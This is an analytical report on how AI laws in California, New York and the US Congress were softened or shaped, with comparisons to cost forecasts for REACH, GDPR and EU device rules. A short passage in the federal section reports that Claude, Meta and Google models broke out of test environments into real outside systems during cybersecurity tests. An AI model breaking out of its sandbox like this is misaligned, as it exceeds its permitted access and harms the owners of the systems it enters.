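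SB 53 also omits the Board of Frontier Models and its binding rules for auditors. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025.

Newsom did not explain why each of these duties was missing. The veto had probably ruled out most of them before drafting began, because Wiener needed Newsom's signature and worked with his staff on the text. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as good for the industry. Competitiveness is therefore a likely reason for the lighter duties, but the evidence is about the law as a whole rather than individual duties.

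### New York's RAISE Act

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept the central duty of SB 1047. Large developers could not release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Large developers also had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

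The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered. But the bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, checks on cloud customers and new regulator.

Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. She first proposed replacing most of its text with California's, then reached a compromise with the legislature. She signed the original bill in December in return for the legislature's promise to amend it, and the amendment passed in early 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

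The amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, however, and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers it oversees.

When Hochul signed the bill, she said it built on California's law and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. Consistency is the recorded reason for the changes, and it fits the new threshold and the shared model of published plans. It does not explain New York's higher fines for repeat violations and shorter deadline, which legislators probably won in bargaining. Companies had lobbied against the original bill, but there is no record of Hochul saying it would drive them away, so it is unproven that the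 competitiveness argument influenced her changes.

### Why some opponents accepted the later laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, responded favourably after Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while asking for a national standard.

The simplest explanation is that the later laws required much less. Lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law added little work for them and required the same of rivals that had done less. Anthropic accepted less than it had once thought necessary. In its 2024 letter, it had warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", and had called for stronger incentives such as liability. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety plans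 but does not require those plans to be strong.

Agreement with rules elsewhere is a partial explanation. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, which Lehane said already contained requirements similar to those California was considering. He also warned that inconsistent rules would burden American companies but not Chinese ones.

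California granted only a small part of this. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) described a way for companies to satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following federal ones, but signing the EU code does not count as compliance. OpenAI still accepted the law, and it accepted New York's despite the different deadline and the new supervisory office. OpenAI therefore preferred identical rules but did not require them. Both laws had dropped the ban on release and the large penalties before OpenAI welcomed them.

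OpenAI's change of position also weakens its 2024 argument. Kwon had objected to states regulating frontier models at all, but a year later the company accepted two states doing so. Mistral had similarly found the AI Act manageable after warning against binding rules. Companies may also have had a tactical motive, since a light state law could serve as a model for a federal law that would override stricter state laws.

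### The clauses compared

The outcomes in the last column compare the two laws with SB 1047 as introduced.

| Clause | SB 1047, introduced February 2024 | SB 1047, passed August 2024 and vetoed | SB 53, law since 2026 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, from 2027 | Outcome and best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations or similar performance | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on training | $500 million revenue | Narrowed. Protection of small firms |
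| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency and new board | None; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | None; Attorney General enforces | New office in the financial regulator | Removed in California; narrowed in New York. Workability and cost |
| Standard of care | Exclude hazardous capabilities or give reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable care | Comply with own published plan | Appropriate safeguards | Comply with own published plan | Narrowed. Workability, then the veto |
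| Release of a dangerous model | Banned | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban | Removed. The veto in California; consistency in New York; competitiveness argument plausible |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required | Not required | Removed. Concern for open-source developers; effect of competitiveness argument unproven |
| Published safety plan | Sent to the state only | Published with redactions | Published with redactions | Published with redactions | Published with redactions | Strengthened. Wish for transparency; companies already did it |
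| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Narrowed in California; deadline unchanged in New York. No recorded reason |
| Maximum fines | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowed. Developers' objections; consistency in New York |
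| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, wider | Yes | No separate clause | No separate clause | Unchanged in substance in California. Support from both sides |

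## Federal AI bills and attempts to override state laws in the United States

The competitiveness argument was one of several pressures that softened bills in California and New York. In Washington, opponents of state regulation have used it to try to stop the states from legislating at all, through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Since May 2025, members of Congress have tried to pass preemption in a budget bill, a defence bill and two bills on frontier AI, and President Donald Trump has tried to get a similar result by executive order. None of these bills has become law with a preemption clause.

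### The race with China

The argument for overriding state laws is strongest when it starts from how companies sell AI. A developer releases a model to the whole country at once, so it must comply with every state law that applies, each with its own definitions, deadlines and penalties. Following the strictest law everywhere is often cheapest. One state's legislators then set national policy for people who never elected them, and they have little reason to weigh national security, which is not their job. If the United States leads China by only a few months, delaying each model by a few weeks could use up much of the lead. Developers also use each model to help build the next, so lost time may be hard to recover. A single federal law would remove the duplicated work.

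The competitiveness argument is a reasonable case for one national standard, but it doesn't justify having no standard at all. Some of the attempts to override state laws proposed no federal standard to replace them.

State rules on frontier AI are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a revenue threshold and a duty to follow a published plan, and OpenAI accepted both. The competitiveness argument for overriding state laws would apply better to laws that delayed releases, but California and New York had already dropped such clauses.

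The argument also depends on China not slowing its own companies. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules are mostly about political content and probably do little to slow the training of models, so this objection is weaker than the other two.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have enforced laws that applied to all technologies alike. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the clause. The research institute LawAI later wrote that it would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing.

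Republicans chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes clauses whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to observe the moratorium to get money from a federal broadband programme. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quoted the law professor Gabriel Weil calling the new funding "a fig leaf" to get round the rule.

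The rewrite did not win over Republicans who liked their own states' laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and musicians, whom Tennessee law shields from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she then withdrew from the agreement. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

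The vote margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz also voted to strike the clause after the deal collapsed. The moratorium failed because it was too broad. Supporters talked about a race to build the most powerful models, but the clause also covered state laws on deepfakes, voice cloning and automated hiring, which have little to do with that race.

### The defence bill and the executive order

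That autumn Republican leaders considered putting preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill. Trump backed the idea in November and warned that China would easily catch up if the United States kept 50 sets of rules. On 26 November Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter from members of Congress to the leaders of both chambers, opposing a moratorium in the defence bill and the executive order that the White House was planning. Republican leaders needed Democratic votes for the defence bill, and some Republicans also disliked the preemption clause. The leaders left it out of the final text in December.

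Trump signed the order on 11 December. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) quotes the order's request that officials draft a "uniform Federal policy framework for AI" for Congress, which would override conflicting state laws. The draft was to leave child-safety laws alone, which removed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

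A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order depended on the courts, the threat to funding and Congress. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, the draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and undergo outside audits. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this restriction could apply to the three state laws on frontier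 developers, in California, New York and Illinois.

The draft was much narrower than the moratorium, because states could still regulate how people use AI. It also included whistleblower protections and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit.

The bipartisan House draft bill to preempt state AI laws for three years had little support. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House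 draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), industry groups opposed the draft too.

Trading federal duties for preemption is difficult mainly because companies gain certainty only if states cannot go further than federal law, while supporters of state laws value them partly because states can go further when Congress does not. LawAI advised against passing the draft, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

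### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with Trahan and four other members, two from each party. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors promised, in a summary, uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Competitiveness is therefore the recorded reason for the clause preempting state laws.

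In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties grow with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents.
- "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.
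- "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough.

"Enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill set no fixed limit on that risk, so a very useful model could carry more of it than a less useful one.

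The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on new findings. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day (Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

In several respects the July bill was stricter than the state laws it would have displaced. Unlike the bill, the California and New York frontier laws do not let the state order a developer to stop using a model. California's SB 53 requires a report on stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured, while the federal bill counted any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident. The bill's "large" tier would also have covered a laboratory that spends billions but earns too little to meet the states' $500 million revenue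 threshold.

But the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computation, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to cover them, and states would have lost the power to regulate those models themselves.

The preemption clause was narrower than in June. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate those who deploy and use AI, and protect minors. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targeted. All three laws already existed, which seems inconsistent with a ban on only "new" duties. The summary gave no end date, although Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*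 (2026) still described a three-year term in September.

The July bill dropped two other parts of the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill lets employees report incidents but no longer protects their jobs if they do. Another essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the June draft gave CAISI $100 million a year and special powers to hire experts, while the July bill creates the Under Secretary in a single definition. The sponsors may have shortened the text to make it easier to pass, but no recorded reason links either cut to competitiveness.

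Some critics of the June draft came to support the later bill. In a set of supporters' statements published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI welcomed the narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and the lack of whistleblower protection.

### How the summer's incidents changed the debate

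One sponsor linked the July bill to an AI system that had broken out of a test environment that week. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September 2026 alignment assessment attributed the break-ins to a misconfiguration that gave the models internet access. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence.

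Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the incidents to demand a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. In a letter to congressional leaders quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

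House Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home for six weeks before the elections without a vote on the bill or any other action on AI. He said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on developing AI would mean "we will lose our edge to China". None of the main bills proposed a moratorium, so he was arguing against a stronger measure than any of them contained.

Johnson's refusal is the clearest effect of the competitiveness argument on federal AI law, because he largely controlled which bills reached the House floor and cited the argument as a reason at the time. The argument was probably not the only cause, since he also thought the warnings about extinction were overstated and Trump opposed new restrictions. Senate leaders were less definite. John Thune, the majority leader, was drafting a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, while his deputy, John Barrasso, cited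 limited time and other priorities.

### What the administration says and what it does

In a September post, Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said that China's president had promised to put nothing in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. The Finnish example concerns building permits, which a law on testing models would not affect.

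New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) describes AI policy under Trump as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. The administration has become more demanding since the autumn. In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a Senate proposal to require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

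The administration opposes AI regulation on the grounds that it would help China, yet it is imposing some of the checks that Congress has been debating, without a law. This weakens its claim that such checks would cause the United States to lose its lead. A law could still be more of a burden than these informal demands, because officials can quickly relax a demand that slows a company down and cannot change a law as easily.

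Some Republicans have moved further. In October, Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act and supported a "kill switch" for models that escape control. Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill that month, which would require tests, public reports, independent evaluation and security measures. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

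### Campaign money

The industry also tried to influence who would write the law. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants one national framework instead of state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It received about $50 million in the second half of 2025, according to its Federal Election Commission filing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave roughly half, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave almost all the rest. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

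On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The filings for 2025 cover only the start of the election campaign, so they understate the total.

These sums could influence a law even if no one asks for a specific clause, because members of Congress know which votes may bring a well-funded opponent. Even so, the text of the main federal bill became less favorable to the largest donors after the elections.

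### The elections and Trahan's revised bill

Many Democrats had considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of its preemption clause, and party leaders resented that Trahan had bypassed them (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who were preparing a rival bill in the House, both said they disliked the act because of preemption. In November the Democrats won control of the Congress that meets in January 2027.

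On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The new version does not override stronger state laws. It keeps a regulator in the Commerce Department, independent verification organisations and a government power to block dangerous models. The July bill was a joint text, but Obernolte, who introduced it, has not formally joined the new version, which leaves it with the backing of one party. Trahan says the two are still talking.

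Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill did not set a level of safety that every model had to reach either. It let the Under Secretary decide what a company's safety plan must contain, but private verifiers would have judged case by case whether a model was safe enough.

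The elections explain the loss of preemption better than the incidents do. Democrats had already rejected preemption in June, before the summer's disclosures, and the November elections changed how much they had to concede to get a bill through the House. The incidents probably did more to win support for the power to halt a model, which now has backers in both parties.

Preemption may return. Most bills need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI laws, has said there can be no compromise without preemption.

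### The clauses compared

| Clause | Starting text | Later versions | State in December 2026, and outcome | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws in general | No enforcement for ten years (House, May 2025) | Tied to broadband money; five years with exceptions | Struck by 99 to 1. Removed | Breadth of the clause; Republican senators' wish to keep their states' laws |
| State laws on AI developers | No state rules on developing models for three years (June 2026) | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk (July) | Stronger state laws survive in Trahan's version. Removed | Democratic opposition, then the elections |
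| Whistleblower protection | Included (June 2026) | Absent (July) | Removed in the July bill | No recorded reason |
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year (June 2026) | New Under Secretary, created in a definition (July) | Regulator in the Commerce Department. Narrowed in the July bill | No recorded reason |
| Federal safety level for models | None; minimum contents for companies' plans (July 2026) | None | None. Unchanged in substance | Preference for private verifiers; competitiveness argument unproven |
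| Power to halt a dangerous model | Temporary orders by the Commerce Secretary (July 2026) | Government can block dangerous models (November) | In Trahan's version. Unchanged in substance | Support in both parties after the incidents |
| Federal testing programme | Run by the Energy Department (Hawley and Blumenthal) | No change | No vote. Unchanged | Leaders' reluctance to regulate; competitiveness argument plausible |

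## Whether the predicted economic damage occurred

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so nobody can check the warnings about the damage one would do. The EU's laws and California's SB 53 are at least partly in force, and researchers have measured some of the costs that lobbyists and officials had forecast. Comparing those costs with the forecasts is difficult because a forecast usually concerns a draft. If lawmakers soften the draft, perhaps because of the forecast, and the adopted law then does little damage, the forecast may still have been right about the stricter text.

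For chemicals, it is unclear even how much REACH was softened. The European Commission (2003) announced that its changes had cut the regulation's direct cost by about 80%. But Reuters reported that the Commission's April estimate had been only €3.6 billion, which would make the cut about a third.

Few studies fairly test whether the predicted damage occurred. A fair test needs a forecast and a measurement of the effects of the same legal text, and a comparison with firms that the law did not affect, because trade, jobs and investment change for many other reasons.

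### Chemicals: the forecast and the bill

The Commission's October 2003 forecast is the easiest to test because it concerned a text close to the one that became law. It put costs at €2.3 billion, or €2.6 billion in 2011 prices. More than half was for testing, and most of the rest was for safety data sheets, fees to the new agency and preparing registrations.

Under REACH, companies registered old substances in three waves, starting with those sold in the largest volumes. In its 2018 review of the regulation, the European Commission compared its forecast with later estimates.

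| Deadline and yearly volume | Forecast of 2003 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: over 1,000 tonnes | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion (range 1.1–4.1) |
| 2013: 100 to 1,000 tonnes | €0.58 billion | €0.46 billion |
| 2018: 10 to 100 tonnes | €0.58 billion | Up to €1.14 billion |
| 2018: 1 to 10 tonnes | €0.30 billion | €0.23 billion |
| All | €2.6 billion | Up to €3.9 billion |

The forecast for 2013 is the Commission's expected cost of about €193,000 per substance multiplied by the 2,998 old substances that companies registered. The actual average was about €153,000, according to RPA's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs*. Consultants surveyed 1,200 businesses by telephone and others online for the study, but only 86 companies supplied the cost data, so the margin of error is wide. The estimates for 2018 are projections made before the deadline, and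 the one for 10 to 100 tonnes is a worst case.

About €0.26 billion of the cost of the first two waves was payments between firms for existing test data, which were income for the sellers. Subtracting these payments leaves up to €3.7 billion, about 40% above the forecast. If the third row matched the forecast instead of the worst case, the total would be €3.1 billion, close to the €3 billion in *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) by ChemSec, a Swedish campaign group.

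The Commission underestimated the cost of REACH partly because Parliament and the Council later required companies to share data and register jointly, which took more administration than officials had assumed. Companies also ran far fewer animal tests than expected, so REACH produced less new information than the Commission had forecast. By 2016 companies had submitted 369 new studies of harm to unborn offspring, against a forecast of 2,893, and had proposed tests in 467 further cases.

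ChemSec compares its €3 billion figure with a Cefic forecast of €20–30 billion and concludes that the industry was wrong. The comparison is unfair because Cefic's forecast included indirect costs across manufacturing. Cefic put direct costs at €4 billion, and economists at Tufts University expected €3.5 billion, according to the environmental news site edie. All three forecasts were roughly right on direct costs.

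### Chemicals: jobs, trade and a softened clause

The main disagreement was about indirect damage. The consultancy Arthur D. Little had forecast the loss of up to 2.35 million German jobs. The whole EU chemical industry employed about 1.2 million people at the time, so most of the losses would have fallen on its customers. No loss on that scale occurred, and German employment rose by several million between 2007, when REACH took effect, and 2018. The worst case was for a stricter plan than the one adopted, and it may have been wrong even about that plan, because it depended on producers withdrawing large numbers of substances.

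The number of substances that disappeared is still unclear. Companies had registered 21,601 by 2018, while the Commission had expected about 30,000. Producers may have dropped some of the missing ones, which would mean the Commission's forecast of 1–2% was far too low. But officials may also have overestimated how many substances companies were selling in quantities above a tonne.

REACH placed a small burden on the companies that stayed. The consultancy Technopolis estimated its average cost between 2004 and 2014 at less than 0.2% of turnover, or 0.8% of value added, based on figures from only 31 companies. Most firms absorbed the cost of the 2013 registrations instead of raising prices. Some moved staff and money from research to compliance, while others used the new data to develop products.

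Europe's share of world chemical sales has fallen from more than a quarter in the early 2000s to about a seventh, as the industry often points out. REACH is unlikely to be the main cause, since importers must register chemicals too and most of the change reflects China's growth. The recent plant closures followed a jump in European energy prices. *Surviving REACH*, a guide that ChemSec published (Massey 2005), reports that a KPMG study done before the law passed found that companies were unlikely to leave the EU to avoid it. The Commission had commissioned the study jointly with Cefic and UNICE, and two environmental groups had withdrawn from it because they thought it was biased towards finding harm.

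The 2018 review also shows a drawback of one concession. Parliament and the Council had cut the data requirements for substances sold in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes, mainly to spare small firms. According to studies for the Commission, the remaining rules prevent only about 10% of the health damage these substances would cause without REACH. The benefits of every option for stricter requirements exceeded the costs, although the first study may have underestimated the costs. The Commission postponed a decision until it had assessed whether small firms could afford the change.

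### Personal data: apps, investors and Google

American companies had warned that the GDPR would cut Europeans off from digital services. Some American newspapers did block European readers, but the large platforms stayed. Economists have found subtler damage, mostly to smaller firms.

In the most cited study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the entry of new ones. They then modelled how developers decide whether to launch an app without knowing if it will succeed, and estimated that in the long run the law reduces both the use of apps and consumers' benefit from them by about a third.

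Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think the economists who attributed the loss of a third of Play Store apps to the GDPR mostly measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop. Europe also supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, which makes a European law an unlikely cause of such a large loss.

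This criticism is strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for new ones. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study by its publisher, the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the number of all new apps. If Google had only been keeping out junk, successful apps should have fallen much less. Kollnig and Binns reply that Google also changed its search and review methods in 2018, which could have hurt good apps too. Without Google's data on removals, nobody can separate the effects of Google's changes from those of the regulation.

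*Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig et al., 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from the British store before and after the law and found little change in how many tracked their users for other companies. This makes a large effect harder to explain, because the law is unlikely to have cost developers much if most carried on as before. The NBER summary, by contrast, describes apps as having become less intrusive.

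The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology start-ups. In their first paper, from 2018, they found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The comparison helps to rule out worldwide trends, but it can't separate a fall in Europe from a boom in America. The paper also covered only the first months after the law began to apply, when investors were most uncertain about how regulators would enforce it.

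The GDPR put small firms at a competitive disadvantage. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study of more than 27,000 websites by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. The study found that concentration among the companies supplying websites with tracking and other technology rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. When websites cut back on suppliers, they dropped the smaller ones first. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

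Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied an online travel company's data and found that the company could observe about 12.5% fewer users after the law took effect. Advertisers paid more for the remaining users, whom they could follow for longer, which offset part of the lost revenue.

The GDPR probably reduced investment and the number of new products in Europe, though by less than the largest estimates imply. The American companies that had warned against it lost the least, and some gained market share.

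### Medical devices: slower, for a different reason

Eucomed's forecasts of delays and costs mostly concerned prior approval, which lawmakers rejected, so nobody can test them. But European patients and manufacturers still faced delays under the milder law they passed instead.

Most of the evidence is in the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the device rules. A new certificate covering both a product and the company's quality system usually takes 13 to 24 months. Manufacturers and notified bodies each account for about half of that time, some of which would also have been needed under the old law. Notified bodies blame poor applications, and 71% of them said more than half of the clinical reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate.

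The industry had expected a public authority's review to cause the main delays. Lawmakers chose expert panels instead, and these had issued only 31 opinions by the time of the evaluation. The larger delay came from approving the certifiers, known as notified bodies, which took an average of 1,041 days per body. More certifiers have since qualified, and manufacturers no longer see their number as a main problem for medical devices.

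Manufacturers reported the following average costs:

| Certificate | Total cost to the manufacturer | Notified body's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system, most recent | €883,000 (56 firms) | €49,000 |
| High- or medium-risk product, most recent | €386,000 (33 firms) | €68,000 |

The notified bodies reported the fees, which are a small part of the total cost. Most of the cost is for staff, documents and clinical data. Companies estimated these costs themselves, knowing that the Commission was considering lighter rules. Large firms' certificates also cost much more than small firms', possibly because they cover more or riskier devices.

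The figures on withdrawals come mostly from industry. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, more than half of manufacturers planned to reduce their product range. In its 2024 survey, only 52% intended to bring their orphan devices under the new law. These are plans, which may overstate what companies did. Hospitals have less reason to exaggerate, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages, though pandemic disruption and supply problems also caused some of these. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before a supply stops. By the time of the evaluation, they had sent about 40 warnings, about a third of them for devices with no alternative.

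Other industry figures look healthy. The European market for medical devices has grown an average of 6% a year over the past decade, and the number of patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024. But the growth in sales may only reflect an ageing population, and patents do not show where companies launch their products. Manufacturers say they increasingly launch in the United States first, which Eucomed had warned would happen.

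Commission officials concluded in the evaluation that they could not yet credibly estimate how much the law alone had affected the availability of devices. Yet in its accompanying proposal to the Council of the European Union, the Commission wrote that the evaluation showed a decrease in the availability of certain devices. The evaluation supports the more cautious conclusion. It has stronger evidence on costs, which the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) calls disproportionate, particularly for small firms and makers of niche devices. The Commission expects its amendments to save more than €3 billion a year, nearly 2% of the value of the European market.

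The benefits are just as hard to measure. Authorities check more than eight times as many product samples as before, and manufacturers' reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% between 2022 and 2024. The rise in reports may reflect better detection or more accidents.

### AI: estimates without measurements

Most of the argument about the AI Act's costs has concerned its rules for high-risk systems. Lawmakers have postponed those rules, so the cost estimates remain forecasts. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, predicted that it would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The center based its prediction on a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS, which had put the extra cost of a system at up to 17%. Researchers at CEPS objected that this rate applied only to high-risk systems, a small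 share of all AI systems, and only to companies that had none of the required controls already.

CEPS was right about its own figure, but its low estimate also depends on assumptions about how many systems would count as high-risk and how many companies already tested and documented their products. The late standards add more uncertainty.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and one forecast about them has failed. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral, warned that Parliament's 2023 version would in effect prohibit European language models. Lawmakers softened that version, but Mistral has since developed new models under the binding duties it opposed, and in September 2025 the Dutch company ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in it. Aleph Alpha moved away from competing on large models in 2024, a year before the duties began. Its founder said a European language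 model was no longer enough of a business by itself.

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, which is too short to show an effect on investment, and the boom in AI spending would hide a small effect. The direct cost is probably low, because the leading developers were already writing safety plans. The law's fullest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so even $5 million a year in compliance spending would be at most 1% of revenue for the developers they cover. The warning that engineers and companies would leave California was about SB 1047, and it cannot be tested because Newsom vetoed that bill.

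### Do strict rules move production abroad?

Economists have studied this question mostly for environmental rules on factories, where the argument that companies will relocate is strongest. Michael Greenstone compared American counties that had to meet strict air-quality rules with counties that did not. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others. Some of these jobs moved to other counties, so the national loss was smaller. But the study shows that rules can shift production when a company can escape them by moving a short distance.

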